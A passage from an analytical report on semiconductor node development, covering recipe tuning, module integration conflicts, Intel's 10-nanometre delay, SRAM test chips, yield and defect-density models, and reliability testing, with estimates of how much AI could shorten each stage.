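Jia and colleagues also used a language model to suggest parameter values, based on the errors so far and a description of the process. After ten rounds, random search had an error of 1.86 on their combined scale. Adding the language model's suggestions reduced the error to 0.77, and adding a statistical model as well reduced it to 0.40. Lam's algorithms lacked this kind of process knowledge at the start. However, Jia and colleagues used it to fit a simulator, not to choose a recipe, and the fitted simulator worked only for the recipe used in the measurements. It can predict the effect of a longer etch or a wider opening, which could save wafers, but not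 the effect of changing the gas. A language-model agent in *VPEvolve* (2026) does tune recipes directly, but they are recipes for mask-correction software, which it can test without wafers.

### Measured on a real machine

Leeftink and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on an industrial machine that cuts finished wafers into chips with a laser. ASMPT, which makes the machine, employs several of the researchers. Cutting happens after all the modules are complete, so it isn't part of developing a node, but the problem is similar. The researchers had to choose 11 settings so that the cuts were fast and narrow without cracking or weakening the chips.

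The program learned in two stages. At first, a technician only inspected the cuts under a microscope, which was quick and used little material. Once the program had narrowed its search, the technician also broke about 20 chips per recipe to measure their strength. An etch team could make fewer cross-sections in the same way if it had a cheap measurement that reliably identified bad recipes.

On production wafers, the search took 174 iterations, four wafers and about three weeks. An engineer normally needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The program therefore saved expert labour but little or no calendar time.

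The program's recipe processed 3.25 wafers per hour, compared with 3.01 for an engineer working from a standard recipe, and the chips were of similar strength. When an engineer refined the program's recipe, the speed rose to 4.03, or 34% above the engineer's first result. In Lam's study, the expert was most useful for finding a promising region and the algorithms for making the final adjustments. Here the best result came from the reverse order, so the best division of work may differ from one process to another.

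Lam has also moved from simulation to real wafers. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor in 2023 that the company was already using the method on real processes "with good results", and told Semiconductor Engineering that this further validated the approach. She did not give the number of trials, the cost or the days saved in either interview. Lam sells etching machines and has to show chipmakers that its machines can produce the required holes, so it has a strong reason to use and promote the method.

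Kanarik and her colleagues expect algorithms to be especially useful when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine. Module teams often retune processes, because even a familiar etch needs adjusting when the layers beneath it change. AI may therefore help more with the many small corrections that come later than with the first search for a recipe.

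## Integration: making all the steps work on one wafer

An etch recipe that makes good holes on test wafers can still fail in the full process, because the steps before and after it also change the wafer. During integration, engineers run all the modules in sequence on full-flow lots, look for conflicts and agree on changes with the module teams. By the rough estimate given earlier, this stage takes longer than pathfinding or module development.

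Modules can lower the yield even when they don't conflict. If a node has 20 modules and each leaves 98% of chips working, only 67% still work after all 20. Conflicts add to these losses, and engineers have 190 pairs of modules in which to look for them.

### How one module spoils another

Heat is a common cause. Whenever engineers heat a wafer, the dopant atoms in its transistors move a little through the silicon, roughly by this distance:

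distance = √(D × t)

Here t is the heating time, and D, the diffusion coefficient, rises steeply with temperature. The movement adds up over all the hot steps, so engineers divide a "heat budget" among the modules. If one team lengthens its heating step, it can spoil a transistor that another team made days earlier, even though the other team's recipe hasn't changed. Once the wafer has metal wiring, temperatures much above 400°C can damage it.

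Films also pull or push on the layers beneath them. Dozens of films together can bend a wafer enough to distort the next pattern or make a layer peel, even if each film alone would leave a test wafer flat.

Alignment errors add up in a similar way. The scanner has to place each pattern on top of earlier ones. If engineers align each layer to the one before it, and the errors are random and independent, the spread after n alignments is:

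total spread = spread of one alignment × √n

Suppose the error in each alignment has a standard deviation of 2 nanometres, and a contact fails when it lands more than 8 nanometres off target. After one alignment, about 1 in 16,000 contacts fails. After four, the standard deviation is 4 nanometres and about 1 in 22 fails, even though every layer met its own specification.

Other conflicts come from later steps. A plasma etch in the wiring can send charge down to a transistor and break its gate insulator, and a cleaning liquid can corrode metal that another module left exposed. Contamination can also spread between wafers, for example when a machine picks up copper from one lot and leaves traces on the next. These problems would not appear in a short loop run on fresh wafers in a clean machine.

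Fixing one problem can create another. In Intel's *Device Engineering* (2025), Chung-Hsun Lin, who leads device engineering at Intel, explains that improving yield, performance or reliability may make the other two worse.

### One fault in a nanosheet transistor

A flaw in the inner spacer, which insulates a nanosheet transistor's gate from its source and drain, can cause problems long after the step that created it. If the cavity etch leaves some spacers too thin, they may still look acceptable in a short-loop cross-section because nothing has attacked them yet. The next team then grows the source and drain against them without trouble.

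Many steps later, a third team etches away the silicon-germanium between the sheets. In p-type transistors, the source and drain usually contain silicon-germanium too, and only the spacer protects them from the etchant. If the spacer is too thin or has a gap, the etchant gets through and hollows out the source or drain. Gate metal can then fill the hole and cause a short circuit.

The damage appears during the third team's etch, but the recipe for that etch may be fine. A gentler etch could leave silicon-germanium between the sheets, and a thicker spacer would raise the transistor's resistance. An earlier heating step may also contribute, because heat spreads germanium into the silicon and makes it harder for either etch to remove one material without removing the other.

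Engineers would have to build most of the transistor to reproduce this fault in a short loop. Even then, a cross-section would probably miss a fault that affects one transistor in a million, because it shows only a few transistors. A chip with billions of transistors would still have thousands of these faults. Electrical tests can check far more transistors at once, but usually only after the wafer has its first metal layer.

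### Finding faults before the wafer is finished

After many of the steps, engineers measure film thickness, line width and alignment on the unfinished wafers, and sometimes they take one wafer out of the lot and cut it open. At the first metal layer, they can test single transistors and long chains of contacts in the narrow strips between chips. The rest of the lot goes through all the remaining steps because faults in the upper wiring and in complete circuits appear only later.

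Teams also prepare wafers for a fix before they know what it will be. They can start a new lot about once a week so that some lots haven't reached the faulty step when the new recipe is ready, or they can hold wafers partway through the flow and release them when needed.

The table uses the illustrative 60-day full-flow lot from earlier. It assumes the fault arises on day 20, the lot reaches first metal on day 40, and measurement, analysis and a decision together take 19 days. In the last column, analysis and decisions are ten times faster, which cuts the 19 days to 6.4.

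| Approach | New recipe ready | Repaired wafers ready to test | Same, with faster analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finished wafers, then start a new lot | Day 79 | Day 139 | Day 126 |
| Test at first metal, then start a new lot | Day 59 | Day 99 | Day 86 |
| Test at first metal, with a lot started every week | Day 59 | Day 82 | Day 68 |
| Test at first metal, with wafers held before the faulty step | Day 59 | Day 79 | Day 66 |

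Early testing and held wafers together save 60 days, while faster analysis saves about 13 days in most rows. Chipmakers already test early and hold wafers, so the last two rows are the fairer starting point for judging AI. In those rows, AI saves about a sixth of the time.

Engineers can hold wafers only at points where a stable film covers them, because some surfaces react with air within hours. If the fault turns out to come from a step before that point, the held wafers already have it. Staggered lots are more flexible but use more wafers. In the example, five more lots go through the faulty step before the new recipe is ready.

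### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel originally planned volume production of its 10-nanometre node for late 2016. In July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, as AnandTech's *intel 10nm and kaby lake* reported. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* cited an earlier estimate that the first product would arrive in 2015.

Intel shipped some 10-nanometre processors in early 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel Has Banner Quarter, Announces 10nm Systems Available In 2019, Stock Tumbles* (2018) described them as low-end chips with the graphics disabled, sold only in China. In April 2018, Intel postponed volume production from the second half of that year to 2019. Intel (2019) reported in its second-quarter results that its Ice Lake processors were shipping and would be in volume systems for the holiday season. The node was therefore two and a half to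 three years late.

Intel had changed many things at once. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), based on a chip from a laptop, found 2.7 times as many transistors per unit area as in the 14-nanometre process. The gate pitch had shrunk from 70 to 54 nanometres and the smallest metal pitch from 52 to 36. Shrinking the cells in proportion to both pitches would have made them only 1.9 times as dense, so Intel also needed more compact layouts.

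WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) describes two of the layout changes. Intel reduced the unused "dummy" gates between neighbouring cells from two to one. It also placed the gate's contact directly above the working transistor. Chipmakers usually put this contact off to the side, where it is less likely to touch the source or drain contacts.

Intel's scanners couldn't print the finest lines directly, so the company used quadruple patterning for the fins and two metal layers. In this method, engineers print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for each one. They then repeat the process to get four. Further masks cut the lines to length, and each mask has to line up with the earlier patterns. Intel also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the contacts and copper with cobalt in the lowest wiring.

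Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, explained the delay on the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). He blamed the low yields on defects caused by multiple patterning, which took up to six layers for some features. He said the transistors worked, but that Intel "bit off a little too much" by targeting a 2.7-fold increase in density. Intel had targeted a 2.4-fold increase at 14 nanometres and planned to return to that figure at the next node, which would use EUV.

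Ann Kelleher, then in charge of Intel's process development, gave a similar answer in *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher* (Cutress, 2022). She said EUV wasn't ready when Intel defined the node, and by the time it was, Intel had no way to add it to the process. According to Jones's *Intel 4 Deep Dive*, Intel executive Ben Sell said in a 2022 briefing that the company had tried to do too much at once.

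These explanations are plausible but incomplete, because none includes a yield figure or a specific conflict between two modules. The lack of EUV can't be the whole reason, since TSMC began volume production of its first 7-nanometre process without it in 2018, though at slightly wider pitches.

Outside analysts have looked for further causes in what Intel changed later. James, an analyst at TechInsights, calls cobalt wiring "a bit of a misstep", because Intel went back to copper at Intel 4, the node after the 10-nanometre family. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* notes that cobalt is harder to work with, but only speculates that it contributed to the yield problems. James also points to the wire ends. Intel had set a minimum distance between them without fixing their positions, so overlaps with neighbouring layers varied and were hard to monitor.

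| Feature | 10-nanometre family | Intel 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density gain | 2.7 times | About 2 times, high-performance cells | Intel's figures, in Intel and Jones |
| Finest patterning | Multiple exposures without EUV | EUV on several layers | Intel's statements, in Cutress and Jones |
| Pitch of the second metal layer | 36 nm | 50 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
| Lowest wiring | Cobalt | Copper surrounded by cobalt | James; WikiChip Fuse |
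| Contacts | Cobalt | Tungsten, reportedly | James |
| Wire ends | Minimum spacing only | Fixed grid | James; WikiChip Fuse |
| Contact above the working transistor | Introduced | Kept and refined | Jones |

Intel made some changes to improve performance rather than to fix faults. Later versions of its 10-nanometre process added a wider gate pitch of 60 nanometres so that transistors could carry more current, WikiChip Fuse explains. In the fourth version, Intel 7, TechInsights found only this pitch in the logic. Jones calculates that the wider pitch and taller cells together reduced density from about 100 to 65 million transistors per square millimetre.

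How much AI could have shortened the delay depends on how well Intel already understood the yield problems. In April 2018, Krzanich said his engineers understood them and had defined improvements, but these would "take time to implement and qualify". Ice Lake shipped about 15 months later, enough time for five consecutive cycles of the illustrative 89 days. Tenfold faster analysis and decisions would have saved about two of those months. But Krzanich was reassuring investors, and if his engineers understood less than he claimed, faster diagnosis could have saved more.

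Multiple patterning also slowed learning. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* notes that the extra exposures lengthened the manufacturing cycle. At one day per mask layer, using six exposures instead of one adds five days to every full-flow lot. Sell said Intel 4 needed three to five times fewer steps where EUV replaced multiple exposures.

### Testing backside power on an older transistor

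Intel was more cautious when it moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, a technology it calls PowerVia. Engineers first build the transistors and signal wiring. They then flip the wafer, polish away nearly all the silicon and add the power wires on the newly exposed side.

This could harm transistors that worked well before. Intel worried that heat would build up in them, because the silicon that normally carries it away is gone. The heavy polishing was another risk. Faults in finished chips also became harder to find, because existing techniques reached the transistors from the side that the power wires now cover.

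Intel planned to introduce PowerVia, its backside wiring, together with its first nanosheet transistor, RibbonFET. To separate the two risks, it built a test node that combined the new wiring with the proven FinFETs of Intel 4. Engineers already knew how those transistors should perform, so if one behaved differently, they could suspect the wiring. The designers also deliberately hid errors in the test chip, and the team checking it found them.

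Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* (2023) reports 6% higher frequency and more than 30% less voltage droop, the dip in supply voltage when circuits draw current. Circuits filled more than 90% of the available cell area in large parts of the chip. Sell said the transistors looked very close to those in Intel 4. The release mentions "solid yield and reliability metrics" but gives no numbers.

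The split also gave Intel a fallback. According to AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek*, the company could have shipped RibbonFET chips without PowerVia if the backside work had gone badly. Kelleher described a wider policy, in place since August 2020, of preparing alternatives to risky steps and deciding in advance when to switch. At 10 nanometres, by contrast, Intel couldn't switch to EUV when it became available.

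The test could not reveal conflicts between backside power and RibbonFET, because the test chip had no RibbonFETs. Intel first planned to combine them in its 20A node in 2024, but it says RibbonFET first appeared in the following node, 18A. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in July that 18A yields were ahead of expectations and that several products were in volume production. He gave no yield figure, and nobody can know how 18A would have gone without the test. Still, a separate test node seems worth the effort to rule out many causes of problems before combining the two technologies.

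### What virtual fabrication can predict

In virtual fabrication, software applies every deposition, etch and polish, in sequence, to a three-dimensional model of the chip. Engineers can vary each step slightly over thousands of runs and see how the finished shape changes. Lam extended one such program, SEMulator3D, for its recipe competition.

The method works well for geometric faults. Given the alignment errors in the earlier example, about 455 of 10,000 virtual contacts would miss their target, enough for the team to notice the problem before it processes a wafer. The software could also have shown Intel's engineers how far the ends of their wires might overlap the next layer. But the team has to enter how much each step varies, and for a new step it can learn that only by measuring real wafers.

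Accuracy is also a problem. The simulated fin described earlier was off by as much as 2.5 nanometres even after calibration. With the same error, an inner spacer predicted to be about 5 nanometres thick could be only half that. Engineers may learn from such a model that thin spacers are dangerous, but not whether a particular wafer has any.

A purely geometric model also leaves out contamination, corrosion, poor adhesion and plasma damage. Some of these can be modelled physically, but engineers have to suspect the problem before they include it. Krzanich attributed the 10-nanometre yields to defects from a very large number of patterning steps, which a geometric model would only partly capture. A program can count the steps, but estimating how many defects each one leaves requires measurements.

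### Machine learning on unfinished wafers

A model trained on earlier lots can use in-line measurements to predict which wafers will fail. It is most useful when a familiar step drifts in a way the measurements capture. For example, if a film is too thick, the model can recommend a longer etch on the same wafer, preventing a failure the team would otherwise discover weeks later.

Engineers have little data for this in early development. A team may have only a few dozen full-flow lots, often run with different recipes, and thousands of measurements from each. If engineers test 2,000 measurements that are unrelated to yield, and accept any correlation that would appear by chance one time in 20, they should expect about 100 false leads. Their knowledge of the process helps them discard most of these, and they can test the rest with split lots.

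False alarms matter too. Suppose 10 of 100 lots have a fatal fault, and a model catches eight of them but also flags nine (10%) of the good lots. A team that stopped all 17 flagged lots would lose more good lots than bad ones, so it would do better to inspect them before deciding which to stop.

A new conflict is even harder because the earlier lots contain no example of it. In the nanosheet case, the spacer is buried, so its thickness may not be in the data. The model might detect an odd optical signal after the release etch, but engineers would still have to cut a wafer to find out what caused it. If the gap affects only one transistor in a million, they would need the electrical test at first metal to find it.

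## SRAM test chips and defect density as readiness gates

When full-flow lots start to produce working circuits, managers need to judge how far the process is from production. Customers are still designing their product chips, so chipmakers build test chips that consist mostly of SRAM, a fast memory found in nearly every processor, and track how many work. *Intel Builds Static RAM on 65nm Process* (2005) calls SRAM the industry's standard vehicle for demonstrating a new process.

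### Six transistors per bit

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, each made of two transistors. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so each inverter's output maintains the other's while the cell has power. Two more transistors connect the cell to a pair of vertical wires, the bit lines, when a horizontal wire, the word line, switches them on.

A 256-megabit block, the size TSMC uses, has about 1.6 billion transistors in its cells alone. Designers pack these cells as tightly as the process allows, so a particle or misplaced contact that would be harmless in a looser circuit can easily break a cell. Each cell also needs closely matched transistors to keep its bit, so the block is sensitive to small variations too.

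To test an SRAM chip, a machine writes a known pattern of ones and zeros, reads it back and lists the addresses where the values don't match. Each address gives a cell's row and column, and so its location on the chip. According to TSMC's *Logic*, N2 fits about 38 megabits into a square millimetre, so a failing address narrows the search for the defect to about 0.025 square micrometres.

The pattern of failures also helps identify the cause. A single bad bit suggests a fault inside its cell, two adjacent bad bits may share a faulty contact, and a full row of bad bits suggests a broken word line. Engineers overlay a map of the failures on inspection images taken while the wafer was still in the fab. If no defect in the images matches a failure, they use the map to decide where to cut the chip open.

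### What memory leaves untested

Logic circuits have no addresses, so if a processor core gives a wrong answer, the fault may be in any of the many gates that contributed to it. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Yield Enhancement* (2001) listed fault location on chips without arrays among the hard problems of the coming years. It measured the difficulty as transistor density times the number of process steps, and projected that this product would grow sevenfold by 2007.

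An SRAM array also repeats the same few shapes millions of times, while logic wiring contains a huge variety of local patterns, some of which may print badly. *Intel First to Demonstrate Working 45 nm Chips* (Bohr, 2006) states that Intel's SRAM test chip included every transistor and wiring feature planned for its 45-nanometre processors, but a test chip can include every feature without every combination of them. Analogue circuits pose a different problem because they can switch correctly and still be too noisy or too far off their intended voltage.

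Chipmakers therefore put other circuits beside the memory. Intel's chip also had a register file, fast input and output circuits, a clock generator and separate test structures. For N2, TSMC made a logic test chip with more than 3 billion gates, including processor and graphics blocks. Engineers can begin with much simpler logic. In *Yield Learning Methodologies and Failure Isolation in Ring Oscillator Circuit* (2019), Chan, Cheng and colleagues describe using ring oscillators to find faults while a technology was still in research. They connected some transistors to the outside so they could measure them one by one.

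### From defect density to yield

If chip-killing defects land at random, a chip of area A catches A × D0 of them on average, where D0 is the defect density. To find the share of chips that catch none, divide the chip into n squares so small that no square is hit twice. Each square has a probability of A × D0 ÷ n of catching a defect, and the chip works only if every square escapes:

yield = (1 − A × D0 ÷ n)ⁿ

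As the squares shrink and n grows, this approaches the usual formula:

yield = exp(−A × D0)

At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip yields 67% and an 8 cm² chip, close to the largest a scanner can print in one exposure, yields 4%. At 0.1, the same chips yield 90% and 45%. This fourfold reduction raises the small chip's yield by about a third and the large chip's elevenfold. A node can therefore be ready for phone processors long before it is ready for the biggest AI chips.

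Chip area is only a rough guide to yield, because a defect causes a fault only if it lands where it can disrupt the circuit. A speck narrower than the gap between two wires won't connect them. NPTEL's *Module 11*, an Indian university course, describes a method in which engineers work out each layer's critical area, where a defect would cause a fault. They then calculate a yield for each layer and multiply the results. Two chip designs of the same size can therefore have different yields on the same wafer.

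### Clustering, repair and faults that aren't random

Real defects often come in clusters, for example along a scratch. Several of them then hit the same chip, which can only fail once, and more of the other chips escape. The 2001 roadmap allows for this with a different formula:

yield = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering. The roadmap uses α = 5, which makes little difference to small chips but doubles the yield of the large chip at the higher defect density.

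| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.4 | 67% | 68% |
| 8 cm² | 0.4 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 48% |

Other losses are systematic. If a pattern always prints too thin near the edge of the wafer, the chips there fail however clean the fab is. The roadmap multiplies the two kinds of yield. For a 1.4 cm² processor, it assumes 83% for random defects and 90% for everything else, or 75% overall. The random losses correspond to 0.14 defects per square centimetre, but a company that counted all its losses as defects would report 0.21 for the same wafers.

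These other losses have become more important. Semiconductor Digest's *A new paradigm for evaluating IC yield loss* attributes this to shorter ramps, which leave less time to resolve conflicts between process steps. STRJ's *Yield Enhancement* (2016), from a Japanese roadmap committee, reports that work on yield models and defect limits for each step had stopped because systematic faults and invisible contamination increasingly affected yield.

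Memory makers can also repair a block by replacing faulty rows and columns with built-in spares. If blocks average one random defect each, 37% work without repair, and 92% work if the spares can fix up to two defects. A yield of 90% means an average of about 0.1 defects per block without repair but 1.1 with it, so the same published yield can correspond to defect densities that differ tenfold. When Wei announced A14's SRAM yield in July 2026, he didn't say whether repaired blocks counted.

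Even after test memory reaches a 90% yield without repair, defect density has to fall a long way before a product is profitable. At N2's density, 256 megabits occupy about 6.7 square millimetres, so a 90% yield implies roughly 1.6 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a product chip of 1 cm² would yield 21%. The real figure would probably be better, since logic is less dense than memory and some of the defects would do no harm.

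### From working memory to a product

Chipmakers use SRAM results to forecast when a node will be ready. When Intel showed its first 45-nanometre chip in January 2006, The Register (2006) reported that such chips let the company predict the speed and production yield of later processors. Intel shipped those processors in the second half of 2007, as it had expected.

Dates are public for several older Intel nodes and for N2, but the companies announced different kinds of results. Intel (2003) reported its first working 65-nanometre SRAM that November. Bohr dates a much larger chip for the same node to April 2004, although Intel (2004) didn't announce it until the end of August. For N2, AnandTech gives average yields instead of the date of the first working block.

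| Node | SRAM result | Date of result | First shipments or volume production | Interval | Source for SRAM result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 90 nm | Working 50-megabit chip | February 2002 | 2003 | 11–22 months | Bohr |
| Intel 65 nm | First working SRAM | November 2003 | October 2005 | 23 months | Intel |
| Intel 65 nm | Working 70-megabit chip | April 2004 | October 2005 | 18 months | Bohr |
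| Intel 45 nm | Working 153-megabit chip | January 2006 | November 2007 | 22 months | Bohr |
| TSMC N2 | About 35% average yield, 256 megabits | April 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30–32 months | AnandTech |
| TSMC N2 | About 70% average yield, 256 megabits | March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 19–21 months | AnandTech |
| TSMC N2 | About 90% yield, 256 megabits | Later in 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10–20 months | TSMC |
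| TSMC A14 | Close to 90% yield, 256 megabits | July 2026 | Second half of 2028 (planned) | 24–29 months | TSMC |

Intel normally takes about a year and a half to go from test chip to full manufacturing, according to eWeek's *Intel Gets on Its Way to 45 Nanometers*. The interval is fairly regular, ranging from 18 to 23 months in the cases with known dates.

However, a process can produce working chips long before it reaches a good yield. Intel's 45-nanometre test chip measured 119 square millimetres. At 4 defects per square centimetre, fewer than 1% of such chips would work, but a wafer holds about 500 of them, so around four per wafer would still work. TSMC's N2 was already producing working chips two and a half years before production, when its average yield was 35%.

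Reported yields can also differ for the same month or year. Cadence, which sells chip design software, reported from a TSMC symposium in 2023 that N2's test memory yielded over 50%, while AnandTech reported 35% for that April. The higher figure may come from better or later lots than the average.

The table includes no nodes that went badly wrong, such as Intel's 14-nanometre node, which was a year late because of poor yields, or its 10-nanometre node, which was delayed even longer. A working SRAM is therefore best treated as a sign of the earliest plausible date for volume production. Failure to produce one on time is more informative, as when Rapidus reportedly missed its summer 2026 target for working memory cells.

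A14 is ahead of N2 on this measure. Two years or a little more before volume production, N2's average yield was somewhere between 35% and 70%, while A14's is already close to 90%. Part of the lead comes from A14's memory being 28% denser, which makes the block smaller and lets it reach the same yield with 28% more defects per square centimetre. A14 also benefits from what TSMC learned about making nanosheets for N2.

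Despite this lead, TSMC plans volume production for 2028, so memory yield probably isn't holding A14 back. Logic may have faults that the memory array doesn't show, and the company also has to finish qualification, customer designs and a new fab. If those set the date, finding memory defects faster would raise A14's early yield without bringing its first products forward.

### Comparing nodes at the same stage

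Companies often judge a new node by plotting its defect density against that of older nodes, with the curves aligned at each node's start of mass production. TSMC did this for N2 in April 2025, two quarters before N2's planned start. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, even though those nodes used the familiar FinFET. TSMC said that large volumes and a wide variety of products speed improvement, because more wafers and layouts expose more faults. N2 had more new product designs at that point than its predecessors did.

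The article is hard to use as evidence. It also describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and closely matching N3's, which is hard to reconcile with N2 being below both. The published chart is an image generator's redrawing of TSMC's slide, and the article gives no defect densities. Without numbers on the vertical axis, a lower curve could mean a small or a large gain in yield. If N2 were at 0.30 defects per square centimetre, the yield of a 1 cm² chip would be less than one percentage point higher than on N3 if N3 had been at 0.31, but 19 percentage points higher if N3 had been at 0.60.

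Charts with numbers are much more useful. 'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm' (Cutress, 2020) gives 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre for N5, read from a TSMC chart of August 2020, when N5 was already in volume production. N7 had reached 0.09 three quarters after it entered volume production. But even these curves depend on when the company declares that volume production has begun. If it postpones the start by two quarters to fix its yield, the node gets six more months of improvement before the comparison, so a late node can look better than one that was on time.

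Intel made a bolder claim for 14A, which it also plans to bring into volume production in 2028. On 26 August 2026, chief financial officer David Zinsner told an investor conference that 14A's defect density was below its target curve and falling faster than on any previous node. He then added that Intel had "not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (2026). Taken literally, the two statements conflict because 22nm was a previous node, so he probably meant that 14A is improving at least as fast as any node Intel has developed since then.

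IBTimes Australia's *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) points out that Zinsner was comparing the speed of improvement. A node that falls from 8 defects per square centimetre to 2 in a year has improved faster than one that falls from 1 to 0.5, but it still has four times the defect density. Intel gave no values for either of the nodes he compared.

The meaning of "defect" may also have changed. Inspection machines have improved since 2010, when Intel's 22-nanometre node was two years from mass production, so Intel may now count flaws it would once have missed. Inspection can also become less sensitive within one project. The 2001 roadmap called for inspection machines to find particles of 78 nanometres during research, 104 during the ramp and 130 in volume production, because more sensitive inspection is slower. If a fab follows that plan, its defect count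 falls between stages even when its wafers stay the same. Calculating defect density from failed chips avoids this problem, but the result depends on the yield formula and on which losses the company includes.

Intel had an incentive to sound confident about 14A, because it had written in its 2025 annual report that it might stop developing the node without a major outside customer. It later softened that warning, and by August it had still not announced a binding contract. On 1 December, Zinsner again based his optimism about 14A on defect density, SRAM yield and performance, but IT之家's *英特尔 CFO：AI 智能体推动 CPU 需求增长* (2026) reports no figures for any of them. Intel has also been vague about 18A, which is already in production. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* noted that when Intel's chief executive put 18A's yield at 70% in November, he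 didn't specify whether he meant chips that work or chips good enough to sell.

Managers can also declare a process ready before its defect density is low. According to Tom's Hardware, 18A still had a high defect density when Intel declared it ready for volume production. A company with an urgent product and small chips may accept a poor yield for a while. The start date for volume production then depends more on how much the company is willing to spend than on the process itself.

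### Waiting for wafers and finding causes

Engineers run repeated learning cycles between gates. Few sources report how much of that time goes to making wafers and how much to finding the causes of defects. The 2001 roadmap does, but its figures are planning targets, not measurements.

The plan assumes that wafers take 25 days to pass through the fab during a ramp, and that engineers need 12.5 days to find and fix each new cause of failure. If no new causes appeared, a year would have room for 14.6 of these 25-day cycles. With one new cause a month, engineers spend 150 days a year (41%) finding and fixing causes, which leaves 215 days (59%) for 8.6 cycles. The plan is for yield to rise from 30% to 80% over that year. If AI made the work on causes ten times faster, the same 8.6 cycles would take 230 days instead of 365.

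Wafers take much longer to process today. If a lot needs 60 days and engineers spend as many days per cycle finding causes as in the roadmap, that work's share of the cycle falls to 23%. In the earlier illustrative full-flow cycle, analysis and decisions took 16%. The roadmap's target was to keep the time to find each cause at about half the wafers' cycle time, which would hold the share at 41% even with slower wafers. A reasonable estimate is therefore that finding causes takes between a sixth and two-fifths of the cycle, with wafer processing taking most of the rest.

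We can use N2's test memory to roughly check what this means for a real node. If we assume random defects and no repair, the rise in yield from 35% to 70% means defect density fell by a factor of 2.9 in 11 months, or halved about every seven months. Just under four consecutive 89-day full-flow cycles fit in 11 months, so each cycle would have removed about a quarter of the remaining defects. If analysis and decisions had been ten times faster, the same number of cycles would have taken about nine and a half months.

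AI could save more time by finding more causes in each lot. If each of those cycles had found as many causes as two did, TSMC would have needed half as many cycles and saved more than five months. The true number of cycles isn't known, because TSMC starts new lots before old ones finish. Whether AI could find that many causes depends on how many faults can be detected in the same lot. One large fault often hides smaller ones. For example, if a transistor never switches on, engineers can't use it to test the wiring above it.

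In SRAM, the failing address already shows roughly where the defect is, so better software can help more with logic. For logic, a program compares the failed tests with the chip's design and lists the places where the fault might be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning* reports that this work slows down in practice because engineers often pass data between teams by hand, the lists contain many false suspects, and the laboratory's findings may never get back to the program. Siemens, which sells software for this work, claims in *To improve yield, find the design-sensitive defects* that combining the lists from many failed chips cuts the time to find a root cause by 75–90%. The laboratory still has to examine the suspected fault before engineers change a recipe.

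Earlier detection can also shorten the wait for wafers. After a year of producing 18A, Intel has invested more in simulation and in inspecting unfinished 14A wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*. In the earlier example of a fault that arises on day 20 of a lot, inspection right after the faulty step would reveal it 20 days before the electrical test at first metal. That would save more time than making analysis and decisions ten times faster. However, inspection can't detect every fault, because some defects that make a circuit fail leave no visible trace.

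## Reliability qualification: tests that run for fixed hours

Yield tests measure how many chips work when they leave the fab, but customers also need those chips to keep working for years. Shauly's *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (2025), a lecture from the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor, gives 100,000 hours (11.4 years) as a typical target for consumer products. Many customers accept five or seven years, while some markets require up to 20. A foundry can't wait that long before it sells a new process, so its engineers expose chips and test structures to more heat, voltage or current than in normal use, and calculate from the results how long they would last under normal conditions.

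### How chips wear out

The insulator beneath a transistor's gate wears out because the electric field across it slowly creates tiny flaws. When enough flaws line up, current breaks through and the transistor fails. Engineers call this time-dependent dielectric breakdown. To measure it, they apply a higher-than-normal voltage to many small capacitors and record when each one breaks down. They repeat this at several voltages and extrapolate to estimate the lifetime at normal voltage. For a quicker test, they raise the voltage steadily until the insulator breaks.

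Transistors can also drift, gradually needing more voltage to switch on or carrying less current. One cause is bias temperature instability, in which heat and the gate voltage trap charge in or near the insulator. Another is hot-carrier damage, in which fast-moving charges hit the insulator at one end of the channel. Engineers keep single transistors under stress and measure them at intervals. A remedy for one kind of drift can worsen the other. According to Shauly, p-type transistors designed to switch on at a higher voltage suffer less from bias temperature instability but more from hot carriers.

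In the wiring, the main danger is electromigration. The thinnest wires carry several million amperes per square centimetre, according to *Electromigration, TDDB and NBTI/PBTI*, and the electrons push metal atoms along with them. Holes open at one end of the wire until it breaks. Engineers send a high current through hot test wires and estimate the lifetime in normal use with Black's equation:

average lifetime = A × J^(−n) × exp(Ea ÷ (k × T))

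Here J is the current density, T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A depends on the wire. The activation energy Ea measures how strongly heat speeds up the failure. The exponent n is about 2 if the wire spends most of its life forming a hole, and 1 if the hole forms early and then grows slowly. A wire tested at ten times the normal current would last 100 times longer at the normal current if n = 2, but only ten times longer if n = 1. Shatzkes and Lloyd warned that such extrapolations can contain significant errors, according to *1980s*, part of a thesis from the Vienna University of Technology.

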